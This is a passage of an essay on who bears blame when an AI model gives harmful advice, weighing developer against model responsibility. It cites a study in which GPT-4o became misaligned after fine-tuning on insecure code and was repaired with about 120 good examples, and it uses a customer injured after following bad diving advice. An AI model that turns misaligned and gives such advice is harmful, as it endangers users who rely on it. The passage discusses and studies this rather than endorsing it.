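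Someone who accepts the duplicated view can hold developers accountable without denying that models can be responsible. But if the model really chose to give the advice, the company might count as having contributed less to the injury, as a bomber does if somebody else, or lightning, relights his fuse. That reduction doesn't depend on the model's guilt, and if Blomberg is right about Stringer, it would do little for a company that intended the result and could predict it.

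People may not reason correctly about this. If they see a model as having its own intentions, they may blame its developer slightly less, as Murray and Lombrozo's participants blamed the tourist slightly less when a murderer acted after him. That reduction was far smaller than the divided view would predict for the careless company. But those participants did not judge a machine with apparent values, and people may treat a company differently from a tourist.

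California's ban on pleading that an AI system acted autonomously applies only in court, and it doesn't control whom the public is angry with.

Anger and attention can behave like a fixed total even if blame doesn't. Journalists have limited space and investigators have limited time, so if they focus on whether a chatbot is evil, they may never ask who checked its training data. This is a practical reason to look at the developer first, even if the model is fully to blame.

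A company can also make amends on the model's behalf with very little retraining. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of good code, after which only 0.1 percent of its test answers were misaligned. The repair may be less thorough than it appears, because *An Emergent Mirage* traces similar rapid recoveries largely to differences in the length of the training answers. Even a perfect repair would correct only the model. If a careless company blamed the model and retrained it, the customer who went diving would still have a complaint against the people who had trained it on bad advice.
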